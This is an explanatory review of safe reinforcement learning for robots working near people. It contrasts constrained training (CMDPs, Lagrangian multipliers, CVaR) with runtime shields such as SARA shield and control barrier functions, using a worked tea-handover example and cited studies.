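# Safe reinforcement learning for robots among people: physical, social and privacy risks

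## Robots that learn among people, and the three kinds of harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Engineers supply a score, called the reward, and the system tries actions and shifts towards those that score higher. Roboticists have used it for walking in four-legged robots, grasping with robot arms and handing objects to people, according to *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023).

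Safe reinforcement learning deals with the harm that a robot that learns among people can do, while it learns and afterwards. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. In a factory the main risk is injury. In a home or a care home a robot can also frighten people, treat them unfairly or make them dependent on it, and its cameras and microphones can expose their private lives.

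### How a robot learns by trial and error

A home robot might be trained to hand a cup of hot tea to an older woman in an armchair. At each moment, the robot is in a state, which consists of the angles of its joints and the positions of the cup and her hand. It picks an action, such as a speed for each motor, and a fraction of a second later it receives a reward and is in a new state. The engineers might give 10 points when she has the cup in her hand and subtract 0.1 points for every second that passes. An episode is one attempt, from lifting the cup until she holds it or the attempt fails. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average score per episode.

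*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the formal version. A function p(s′, r | s, a) states the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The robot maximises the expected value of the return, which in an episode ending at time T is

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T.

A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. The Markov assumption is that the state includes everything from the past that affects the future, which is hard to satisfy with a person in the room. If the woman scalded her hand last week and now flinches at the cup, her nervousness belongs in the state, but no camera measures it directly. Physical facts are partly hidden too. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp. The same is true of her fingers around the handle.

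Two features of this set-up matter for safety. First, the environment includes everything the learning system cannot change at will, even the robot's own motors and the woman. The mathematics represents her only through the probabilities of what happens next. Second, the reward is a single number, so the problem leaves out anything the engineers care about but do not include in that number.

### Why people within reach change the problem

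A chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone, but a robot that learns without a model of its surroundings cannot, according to Gu and colleagues, avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Learning among people also breaks the textbook assumption that each episode starts afresh, however badly the last one ended. If a robot spills tea in a woman's lap, she may be hurt, and she will probably behave differently the next time it comes near, which would also change the probabilities it has been learning.

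Robots can avoid learning everything by direct experience, but each alternative needs something in advance. Several of the methods that Gu and colleagues survey require a set of states already known to be safe, a cautious starting policy, or an accurate model of the robot. A human supervisor can step in before an accident, but Gu and colleagues judge the labour prohibitive for complex tasks. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids risky exploration in the real world by training a vision-language-action model (a large model that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements) on trajectories from a learned simulator. For the tea robot, that simulator would have to predict how an elderly person's hand moves when a hot cup arrives slightly too early.

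Much of this work has focused more on protecting the robot than on protecting bystanders. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names limits during training and protective filters on actions as the established ways to explore safely, and describes their benefit as safeguarding hardware from catastrophic collisions. Gu and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed do not consider interaction with people. Keeping a robot arm from hitting a table is simpler than keeping it from hitting a person, because the table doesn't move.

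### Injury, social harm and privacy harm

Injury is bodily harm, such as when the arm strikes the woman's wrist or the tea scalds her. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) defines physical safety as preventing unwanted contact and, where a task requires contact, keeping the forces below the thresholds for discomfort or injury. A handover falls under the second condition because the robot has to come within reach.

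Social harm covers discomfort, unfair treatment and dependence, and can occur without any contact. Lasota and colleagues imagine a factory robot that works with a sharp blade beside people and stops whenever someone comes too close. Even if it never cuts anyone, working beside it is stressful, and lasting stress damages health. The tea robot could also cause stress by approaching her chair from behind. It could treat people unfairly without anyone intending it. If a neighbour with a tremor takes longer to grip the cup, the robot earns fewer points for each handover to him, and if it chooses whom to serve, it may learn to serve him last. Dependence develops more slowly, and after a year of deliveries she may have stopped walking to the kitchen.

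A person's perceived safety, or how safe she feels near a robot, is distinct from her chance of injury. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) tested perceived safety with volunteers in a simulated rescue. Predictable robot behaviour made participants feel safer, but repeated exposure made those who played casualties feel less safe. The usual sensor measures, distance and speed, would not detect such a change. Fright can also cause physical harm, for example when a startled person falls or drops a cup. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study that drew on caregivers, therapists and relatives, counted an unexpected fright as a danger to residents' physical safety.

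Privacy harm occurs when someone learns things about a person that she did not agree to share. The robot needs cameras to find her hand, but they also capture her medicines, her visitors and whether she is dressed. 1X has already taken orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. Merritt (2026) reported in Fortune that, for complicated chores, the owner has to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset take control of the robot's body and cameras.

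A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the hot tea, the moving arm or the live camera. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same tea carries less risk in a lidded cup. A constraint is a stated limit on something measurable, such as a maximum speed for the hand holding the cup when it is within a metre of her. A violation is a breach of that limit. It may not hurt anyone, and harm can still occur without a violation if the limit is too loose or covers the wrong quantity.

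Public reports easily mix up hazards and harm. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes a hazard. It lists cameras, microphones and remote operators as ways household data could get out, and records no actual harm. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes an alleged harm. A parking attendant says a Starship delivery robot knocked her to the ground in 2023. A robot moving among pedestrians is a physical hazard whether or not it learned to drive by trial and error.

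### Why a penalty is not a limit

The obvious way to make a learning robot careful is to give it negative rewards for harm, but a large enough reward for speed can outweigh them. Sutton and Barto's chapter suggests negative rewards when a robot bumps into things or when somebody yells at it.

Suppose the tea robot can hand over the cup slowly, in 20 seconds, or quickly, in 8. The arm strikes the woman's hand in 1 of every 1,000 slow handovers and 20 of every 1,000 quick ones, and she gets the cup either way. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies generally.

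| | Slow | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Score before any penalty | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Collisions per 1,000 cups | 1 | 20 |
| Average score, 50 points off per collision | 7.95 | 8.20 |
| Average score, 100 points off per collision | 7.90 | 7.20 |
| The same, with the charge for time doubled | 5.90 | 6.40 |
| Within a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 cups | yes | no |

With a penalty of 50 points per collision, the quick handover scores higher, and the robot hits the woman once in every fifty cups. At 100 points, the slow handover scores higher. If somebody then doubles the penalty for time, perhaps because customers complained about waiting, the quick handover scores higher again, even though the collision penalty has not changed. The two handovers score equally at a collision penalty of about 63 points under the original time penalty and about 126 under the doubled one. An engineer would need to know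 the collision rates beforehand to calculate these thresholds, and the robot does not start with those rates either. If it tried the quick handover 500 times to find out, it would hit her about ten times.

With a limit, engineers count collisions separately from the score and have the robot earn as many points as it can while causing at most 5 collisions per 1,000 cups. A robot that always used the quick handover would break this limit, however many points it earned for each second saved. The limit still has to be worded carefully, because a robot that was quick with one cup in five and slow with the rest would average just under 5 collisions per 1,000 cups and comply.

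Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general case against using fixed penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. Their simplest example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x, and no value of c gives that answer. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can be slow. In one of their cases, where a network had to lose half its parameters, the search took seven full training runs. Each extra run would bring a robot that trains around people into more contact with them.

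They also raise a point about accountability that applies directly to robots. Raising a limit from 5 collisions to 20 is a visible decision that a regulator or a family could contest, but lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect and looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data, and that a penalty may suit a quantity that is only a preference. By that reasoning, a scald calls for a limit and the waiting time does not. Discomfort and privacy are harder to place. 1X lets owners bar NEO from parts of the home, which is a limit. But its founder also treats privacy as a trade-off, as a penalty does, describing it as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote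 VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

### How unevenly researchers have studied the three harms

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (December 2025), a review from the University of Szeged, shows roughly where research has concentrated. Its search of three databases found 3,973 records, and screening left 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. The largest share dealt with physical safety, followed by ethical and social questions. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity and software or with standards and regulation. The field is growing fast, with 50 of the 121 studies dating from 2025 even though the search ended in early October.

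Privacy has no category of its own in that count and falls partly under cybersecurity and partly under ethics, which may be a sign that the field seldom treats it as a safety problem. Yet privacy and physical safety are connected. The review describes how an attacker who tampers with a robot's software update could steal its camera feeds or switch off its collision avoidance. The large number of papers on physical safety also doesn't mean that researchers work carefully. The review cites Arents and colleagues, who found that more than half of the studies of human-robot collaboration they examined referred to no safety standard and that a quarter reported no explicit safety measures during experiments.

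The map covers only humanoids, excludes papers in other languages and unpublished company work, and does not grade the quality of the studies. It shows where researchers have put their effort, which may not be where the harm is greatest.

### Four views of where safety should come from

Some researchers want to build safety into learning by training the policy under a limit on harm (a constrained Markov decision process). Others don't trust any learned policy to stay within a limit, so they put a separate program, called a shield, between the policy and the motors to replace dangerous actions. A third group holds that engineers cannot write down most of what people mind, so the robot should learn its limits from people's corrections and judgements. A fourth group would handle safety outside the software, through standards and restrictions on where and how people use the robot. 1X already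 applies such a restriction to NEO, which its founder says cannot pick up hot, heavy or sharp things, including the tea.

Developers can combine these approaches, but there is disagreement about which ones are reliable enough to depend on. A robot can measure speed and force, but a training limit or a shield can't prevent humiliation or dependence until someone finds a way to quantify them. Another dispute is whether results from simulated people or laboratory volunteers apply to the people robots will work among. The Szeged review cites a study in which older adults thought better of a robot after meeting it than after seeing photographs, so their opinions depended on how they encountered it. The three kinds of limit can also conflict in a single handover. Blurring the woman in the camera image protects her privacy but may hide the hand that the robot has to avoid scalding.

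## The first view: train the robot under a limit on harm

Supporters of limits during training argue that training can reshape the whole handover, whereas a checking program that steps in at the last moment can only brake or divert an arm that is already close to the woman's hand. If every practice run penalises the policy for knocks and scalds, the robot can learn to approach from the front, hold the cup low and slow down well before her fingers reach it, without anyone having to specify those habits. An early movement that leads to a collision three seconds later receives part of the penalty, so the robot learns to plan ahead to avoid harm.

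The approach also works for many kinds of harm. Engineers can limit any harm they can measure with a number, such as newtons of force on a person's wrist, seconds spent behind someone's chair or camera frames that show someone undressed. The limit protects people less if the number measures the harm poorly.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps a second running total beside the reward. At each step the robot receives a reward and also a cost, which is zero or a positive number that stands for harm or the risk of it. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a book of 1999. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the usual form:

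maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is the expected total reward in an episode, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit, or budget. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways an episode could go. A robot with several kinds of cost can have a separate budget for each.

The simplest cost is 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses costs of this kind because the budget is then a rate. The limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 cups becomes J_C ≤ 0.005.

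Many implementations discount later rewards and harms, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step that passes. This matters more for harm than for reward. With γ = 0.99, a collision 150 steps into a handover counts about 22% as much as one at the start. Harm in a handover comes mostly at the end, when the cup reaches the hand, so a limit on the discounted total allows more harm than the same limit on the undiscounted total. Tetteh and Fleming discount during training but evaluate the finished policies on undiscounted totals.

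### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. It brings back the penalty for harm, but training sets the size of that penalty. The method combines the two totals into one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Training then repeats a short cycle. The robot runs a batch of episodes, and the software averages their costs. It updates the multiplier by the rule that Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, give for the basic method,

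λ_new = max(0, λ + α (J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. Then it adjusts the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose the multiplier is 1, the step size is 0.5, and the robot has averaged a cost of 0.3 per handover against a limit of 0.1. The new multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.1, so each unit of cost now takes 10% more off the score. If the next batch averages 0.2, the multiplier rises again to 1.15. If the batch after that averages 0.05, which is under the limit, the multiplier falls to 1.125 and the robot can hurry slightly more.

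The slow and quick tea handovers show the benefit. With a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 cups, the multiplier rises towards about 63 points per collision, the penalty at which the two handovers score equally. Nobody has to know the collision rates beforehand. If the engineers later double the penalty for waiting, the multiplier rises to about 126 automatically, and the limit stays the same.

The same example shows a weakness. Just below 63 points the robot always chooses the quick handover, and just above it the slow one, so training can swing between 20 collisions per 1,000 and 1. Ding and colleagues explain that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the constrained quantity oscillates around its limit or overshoots it. They add an extra penalty that grows with the square of the excess, and a term that reacts to how fast the constrained quantity is changing. They tested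 this on a simulated four-legged robot whose joint torque was allowed to exceed 75 newton metres in at most 5 samples out of 100,000. Without the second term, several of five training runs broke that limit. With it, the runs met the limit on average, though an individual run may still have broken it.

### Constrained policy optimisation

In 2017 Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel published constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which aims to respect the limit at every update, not just by the end of training. Each update uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect total reward and total cost. The cost estimate is the current total plus the estimated difference in cost between the new actions and the old ones. The algorithm then considers only changes that keep the estimated cost within the limit and stay inside a "trust region", a neighbourhood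 of the current policy small enough for the estimates to be roughly right, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

That would suit a robot learning beside a person, if the estimates were good. Ding and colleagues point out that trust-region methods also take a lot of computation, because they have to solve a large system of equations at each update, and that simpler Lagrangian methods can do as well or better. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on a simulated task in which a robot steers to a goal past hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, at 19. But it earned a reward of 2.9, while the three best algorithms earned about 25, so it seems to have kept its cost low largely by not doing the task.

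### What an average can miss

A robot could hand over tea under either of two policies. Policy A has a cost of 0.1 in every handover, perhaps because the cup briefly presses against the person's knuckles. Policy B has no cost in 99% of handovers and a cost of 10 in the remaining 1%, perhaps because the tea scalds them.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per handover | 0.1 | 0.1 |
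| Average cost over the worst 5% of handovers | 0.1 | 2 |
| Chance of a cost above 5 | 0% | 1% |

Both policies meet a limit of 0.1 on average harm. The Lagrangian method does not distinguish between them, because its multiplier responds only to the average. The second row gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level, which is the average harm over the worst 5% of handovers. For policy B, these are the 1% with a harm of 10 and another 4% with none, so the CVaR is 2. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would allow policy A and rule out policy B.

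*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines CVaR for a worst fraction ε as the average of the cost distribution's top ε, and limits that number instead of the mean. An equivalent formula is easier to use in training:

CVaR = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / ε },

where C is the total cost of an episode. For policy B the best choice of u is 0, which gives 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 again.

A chance limit, or value-at-risk limit, caps the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, such as a 1% chance of exceeding 5. It is easy to explain to a family or a regulator, but it ignores how far the cost exceeds the level. If policy B's rare scalds became ten times as severe, the chance would still be 1%, while the CVaR would rise from 2 to 20. CVaR is stricter, since keeping the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes below a level guarantees that at most 5% of episodes exceed it.

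A per-step limit applies at every moment. For example, the force on the hand must never exceed a set value. This suits physical injury, because a hard blow does just as much harm after a gentle approach. But training often enforces such a limit only on average. Ding and colleagues trained a simulated arm to keep its joints below 90% of their maximum speed, but counted the limit as met if at most 1 step in 1,000 broke it.

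### Training on a distribution of costs

To train against CVaR, the software needs to predict more than the average cost an action will lead to. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict quantiles, which are the costs that 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of outcomes would stay below. The network's design forces the quantiles to come out in ascending order.

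The software also keeps a running estimate of the cost threshold that only the chosen worst fraction of episodes exceeds. It raises the estimate if too many episodes in a round exceed it and lowers it if too few do. The policy's penalty is the multiplier times the average of the predicted quantiles that lie above the threshold minus the cost so far in the episode. The robot's state has to include that cost so far, because a robot that has bumped into three chairs is closer to the threshold than one in the same spot that has bumped into none.

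In ten navigation scenarios, the robot trained to limit the tail of the cost distribution reached the goal 98.3% of the time and collided 1.7% of the time. An algorithm that limits only the average cost had a lower average, 1.17 against 1.52, but collided 4.0% of the time. The theory predicts this pattern, but the results varied by almost 5 percentage points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Targeting the tail also did not guarantee few collisions, since an older CVaR method in the same comparison collided 24% of the time.

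### ContactRL: taking objects from a hand

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take small objects, such as a screw, from a person's open palm. The gripper has to touch the hand, so they limited the contact force to 50 newtons, which may or may not be the right limit for a hand.

ContactRL puts safety into the reward instead of solving a CMDP. The robot gains reward for gentle contact and loses it for contact above 50 newtons, while other terms reward reaching the object and discourage jerky or abrupt movement. The researchers tried five sets of weights for these terms. When they rewarded only reaching, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded the force limit. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, doubling its weight made the arm too cautious, and the final mixture reduced violations to 0.2%. Ramirez and colleagues warn about this kind of manual search, which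 was practical here because the researchers used a simulator that modelled the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram.

They compared the result with CPO and with a Lagrangian method over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| | Task success | Violation rate | Contact force, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.20% | 9.90 ± 14.70 N |
| CPO | 33.33% | 2.41% | 6.09 ± 44.02 N |
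| Lagrangian method | 55.60% | 0.20% | 14.77 ± 29.55 N |

The abstract gives the success rate as 87.7%, and elsewhere the paper counts one violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%, so the last digits are not very reliable. CPO had the lowest average force but the most violations. Much like policy B, it made mostly light contacts and occasionally very hard ones.

At face value, ContactRL's tuned penalty outperformed two methods that use formal limits. The comparison probably overstates ContactRL's advantage, because Mulkana and colleagues report trying five versions of their own reward but no similar tuning for the other two methods. It does show that a robot trained under a formal limit still needs a reward that makes the task learnable.

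People took part only after training. Twelve healthy volunteers completed 360 handovers, and the force stayed below 10 newtons in all of them and below 7 newtons in 95%. But the arm ran with an added shield that capped its kinetic energy at 0.3 joules, so the trials tested the policy and the shield together. There were also too few trials to confirm the simulated violation rate, because a true rate of 0.8% could have produced no violations even if all 360 handovers were independent. The volunteers were told to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot finish.

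### GentleHumanoid: a force setting that users can change

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid that could hug a person or help someone out of a chair, with arms that yield when pushed. During training, they drew a new force threshold between 5 and 15 newtons every five seconds, instead of fixing the limit beforehand as a CMDP normally does. The policy received the threshold as an input, so a user can later set a low threshold for a hug and a higher one for lifting without retraining the robot.

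Training enforced the threshold in two ways. It rewarded the robot for copying an idealised arm on springs, whose pull could not exceed the threshold, and it penalised the robot if the contact force went more than 10 newtons over. With the threshold at 5 newtons, the penalty started only above 15, so the threshold sets how soft the robot is more than it limits the force. Virtual springs stood in for people during training, pushing and pulling on the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands.

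The comparison policies were an ordinary motion-tracking policy and one trained to withstand pushes of up to 30 newtons. The researchers used a force gauge to pull the wrist of a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Moving the arm took a peak force of 24.59 newtons with the ordinary policy and 51.14 newtons with the push-resistant one. GentleHumanoid, set to 10 newtons, gave way at 5 to 15 newtons. It also kept pressures moderate when hugging a mannequin, even when the mannequin was out of position.

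The robot also hugged and assisted real people, but only in demonstrations. Lu and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how much force was applied to their bodies. They do report that forces on the real robot occasionally exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 newtons, which is a small overshoot for a threshold of 15 newtons but a large one for a threshold of 5.

### SafeVLA: a limit for a general-purpose model

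*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model. It is the only one of the three projects that used a true CMDP. The robot had to find objects, pick them up or fetch them in simulated homes drawn from 150,000 computer-generated scenes. The limit on harm covered the robot getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting things it had seen but could no longer see, damaging fragile items, knocking over precarious objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

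The main result is an 83.58% reduction in violation cost, with slightly better task success, compared with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success and ignores safety. A fairer comparison is with the version of FLaRe that subtracts the same costs from its reward.

| | Cost: find | Cost: pick up | Cost: fetch | Success: find / pick up / fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 1.854 | 0.372 | 8.084 | 86.5% / 92.8% / 63.7% |
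| FLaRe | 12.356 | 7.076 | 43.364 | 82.2% / 91.2% / 60.5% |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 4.755 | 7.496 | 18.19 | 75.0% / 91.8% / 45.0% |

The 83.58% matches the fall in the total cost across the three tasks. Compared with the version with a penalty, the total falls by 66%, which is still a strong result and a better measure of what the limit adds. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, and those that met the limit all had lower success rates than the self-adjusting multiplier.

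Each budget was set at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had settled at, so a reduction of around 80% is roughly what the limit required. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't establish how much harm a household should accept.

Another test supports the claim that the robot had learned caution as a habit. When the researchers gave it tasks it could not complete, its average score for unsafe behavior was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things.

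None of the five kinds of violation involves a person. Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles in a pick-up task, but they provide only videos of this, without measurements.

### Breaking the limit while learning

One objection is that the robot has to break the limit to learn to respect it. The multiplier rises only after the average harm exceeds the limit, and by then the robot has already knocked into or scalded people.

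The usual response is to train the robot in simulation, as all three projects did. The learned simulator in *SafeDojo* also predicts the safety costs of an action, so scoring harm doesn't require a real accident either.

For injury this reply is mostly convincing, because a simulated arm can strike a plate any number of times without hurting anyone. But a robot whose exploration is safe only in simulation has to stop exploring once it reaches the home, so it cannot learn by trial and error how a particular woman reaches for her cup. The limit also holds only for the world the robot practised in. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in their simulated homes, without moving any furniture, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.854 to 3.095, above the limit of about 2.3. Real people differ from a flat plate or a set of springs by much more than a change of colour.

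### Keeping the limit in the worst cases

The other main objection is that a limit on the average permits policy B. Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies for 100 episodes on three navigation tasks and averaged the cost of the worst ten episodes. These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. CPO's overall average was 19, under the limit of 25, but its average over the worst ten episodes was 139.

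Tail measures, which limit the cost of the worst outcomes, helped on some tasks but not others. Tetteh and Fleming tested four families of stronger limits, including a CVaR method with a learned cost distribution. On a navigation task with many hazards, tightening the limit drove the reward towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail cost within budget while keeping the reward.

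They argue that controlling the tail depends on whether the robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. By that standard, the tea handover looks manageable, because the slow version is nearly always safe and still earns most of the points. Carrying the tea across a room full of playing children may be more like the navigation task.

Tail measures also need examples of rare events. A batch of 100 handovers under policy B contains no scald 37% of the time, and the estimated CVaR is then 0. With one scald it is 2, and with two it is 4. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that such estimates become unstable when the permitted rate of violations is very low, as it would need to be for scalds. If a scald happened once in 100,000 handovers, engineers would need about 300,000 handovers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Training on the tail can also slow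 learning. According to *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), it gives less weight to the most successful episodes, so the robot may need more practice.

Engineers can stage rare events to help a robot learn what to do in a bad situation. Zhang and colleagues filled their training homes with narrow corners and knives on table edges. When they trained the same method in plain single rooms without these hazards, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.854 to 5.01. But staging doesn't show how often a bad situation arises, so the worst 5% of staged handovers is not the worst 5% of handovers in a home.

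*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) drops the sum of costs for most of training. Its software estimates, for each situation, the smallest safety margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on. Training improves only task performance where that margin is positive, and only safety elsewhere. In five simulated settings, this cut violation costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. But when an arm had to reach past a single upright cylinder, it did so without a violation in only 45% of attempts, compared with 34% for SafeVLA. The method also needs a lot of practice close to danger, which Tayal and Nambi acknowledge is hard to arrange when unsafe events are very rare.

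Even with better training, the final policy is a neural network whose commands go to the motors unchecked. *VLSA* (2025) argues that SafeVLA's training lowers the chance of a violation, but that no mechanism enforces a boundary while the robot is running. Mulkana and colleagues took a similar view of their own policy and kept the shield on for all 360 handovers.

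## The second view: check every movement with a separate system

No practical number of tests would show that a trained policy is safe enough to work beside people. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots sharing a workspace with people commonly have to meet performance level d in the industrial standards, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone, a robot would have to run for about three million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. The count would start again after any change to the policy.

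The alternative is to leave the policy unproven and use a shield to replace its dangerous actions. The shield can be small enough for engineers to prove what it does, which they cannot do for a large neural network. Thumm and Althoff argue in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) that even the small chance of collision remaining after constrained training is often unacceptable when the obstacle is a person.

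A shield also works from the first episode, when the policy is still acting at random, whereas constrained training guarantees safety only once learning has converged, as Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A shield is easier to change as well, because engineers don't have to retrain the policy. If the woman in the armchair breaks her wrist, they can lower the permitted force on her hand that afternoon.

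### How SARA shield checks a movement

One of the most developed shields for robot arms is SARA shield, from the Technical University of Munich. The name stands for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis. Reachability analysis means calculating a reachable set, which contains all the positions and speeds that a person or robot could have within a given time. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe the method. The policy might choose a new target for the joints five times a second, while the shield runs a hundred times a second or more. In each cycle it goes through these steps:

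1. It plans the intended movement, which is a few milliseconds of motion towards the policy's target.
2. It adds a braking movement that would bring the arm to a full stop along the same path.
3. It calculates where each link of the robot could be during both movements. This region is narrow, because the shield knows the planned path and only has to allow for small tracking errors.
4. It calculates where each part of the person's body could be in the same period, if it moved in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. It adds an allowance for errors and delays in measuring her position.
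5. It checks whether the two regions overlap anywhere and, if they do, whether the robot would be moving gently enough at that point.
6. If the plan passes, the robot makes the intended movement. If the plan fails, the robot follows the most recent braking movement that passed.

Suppose the tea robot's arm takes 0.25 seconds to stop. The woman's hand could move 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 metres in that time, so the shield has to treat everywhere within 0.4 metres of the hand as a place it might be. An arm that brakes evenly from 0.8 metres per second travels another 0.1 metres while stopping. If the engineers forbid all contact, the gap must be at least 0.5 metres, plus the allowance for measurement error. At half the speed, the same brakes stop the arm in half the time and the gap shrinks to about 0.23 metres, so the shield can let a slow arm work closer to a person than a fast one.

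The argument that the robot stays safe is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as a safe state. Suppose it later has a braking movement that has passed the check. If the next plan also passes, it contains a new braking movement that the robot can use after it moves. If the next plan fails, the robot uses the braking movement it already has and comes to rest. It therefore always has a checked way to stop. The argument does not depend on the policy, so it holds even when the policy is untrained or badly trained.

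The calculation has to be fast, so the shield represents limbs and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Testing whether two capsules overlap takes little arithmetic. Thumm and colleagues measured an average of 0.41 milliseconds for a full check on a laptop processor, compared with their robot's 6-millisecond control cycle.

### Letting the robot touch people gently

Thumm and Althoff's 2022 version required the arm to stop completely before a person could touch it. That rule makes a normal handover impossible, because the cup has to move into the woman's reach. SARA shield allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part and the type of contact. The limits, which come from standards and injury studies, differ greatly between clamped and free contact. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped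 and 0.375 joules if it can move away.

The shield applies the stricter limit unless it can rule out clamping. It can do so if the hand cannot reach a table, a wall or another robot link in the time considered, if the gap between the robot and the surface stays wider than the hand, or if every point on the robot link is moving away from the surface. The tea robot could therefore lift a cup off a table faster than it could put one down near her fingers.

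*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used the same limits to assess a factory robot with learned control. In the zone where the robot slows down for people, its peak energy was 0.295 joules, below SARA shield's limit of 0.49 joules for a blunt contact with the hand. The assessment left out contact with the head. The limit for the face is 0.11 joules, and to meet it the robot would have to slow from 70% of its normal speed to about 43%. A robot serving someone in an armchair would need this lower speed because it moves at about the height of the person's face.

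### Control barrier functions

Another kind of shield limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. A control barrier function, h, is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The shield allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a gain that engineers choose. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

For the distance between the robot and a person, h can be the current gap minus the smallest gap allowed. With a minimum gap of 0.2 metres and a gain of 2 per second, h is 0.3 metres when the gap is 0.5 metres, and the gap may close at no more than 0.6 metres per second. At a gap of 0.3 metres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres the gap may not close at all. The rate includes the person's own movement, so if she approaches at 1.6 metres per second when the gap is 0.5 metres, the robot has to retreat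 at 1.0 metre per second or faster.

That last requirement is a weakness, because an arm with a wall behind it cannot retreat, and an arm holding hot tea could spill it by trying. SARA shield avoids the problem by treating a stationary robot as safe even if somebody walks into it, so stopping is always permitted.

Real motors cannot change speed instantly, so practical versions restrict acceleration. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) use the condition

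d²e/dt² + λ (de/dt) + (λ²/4ζ²)(e − e_min) ≥ 0

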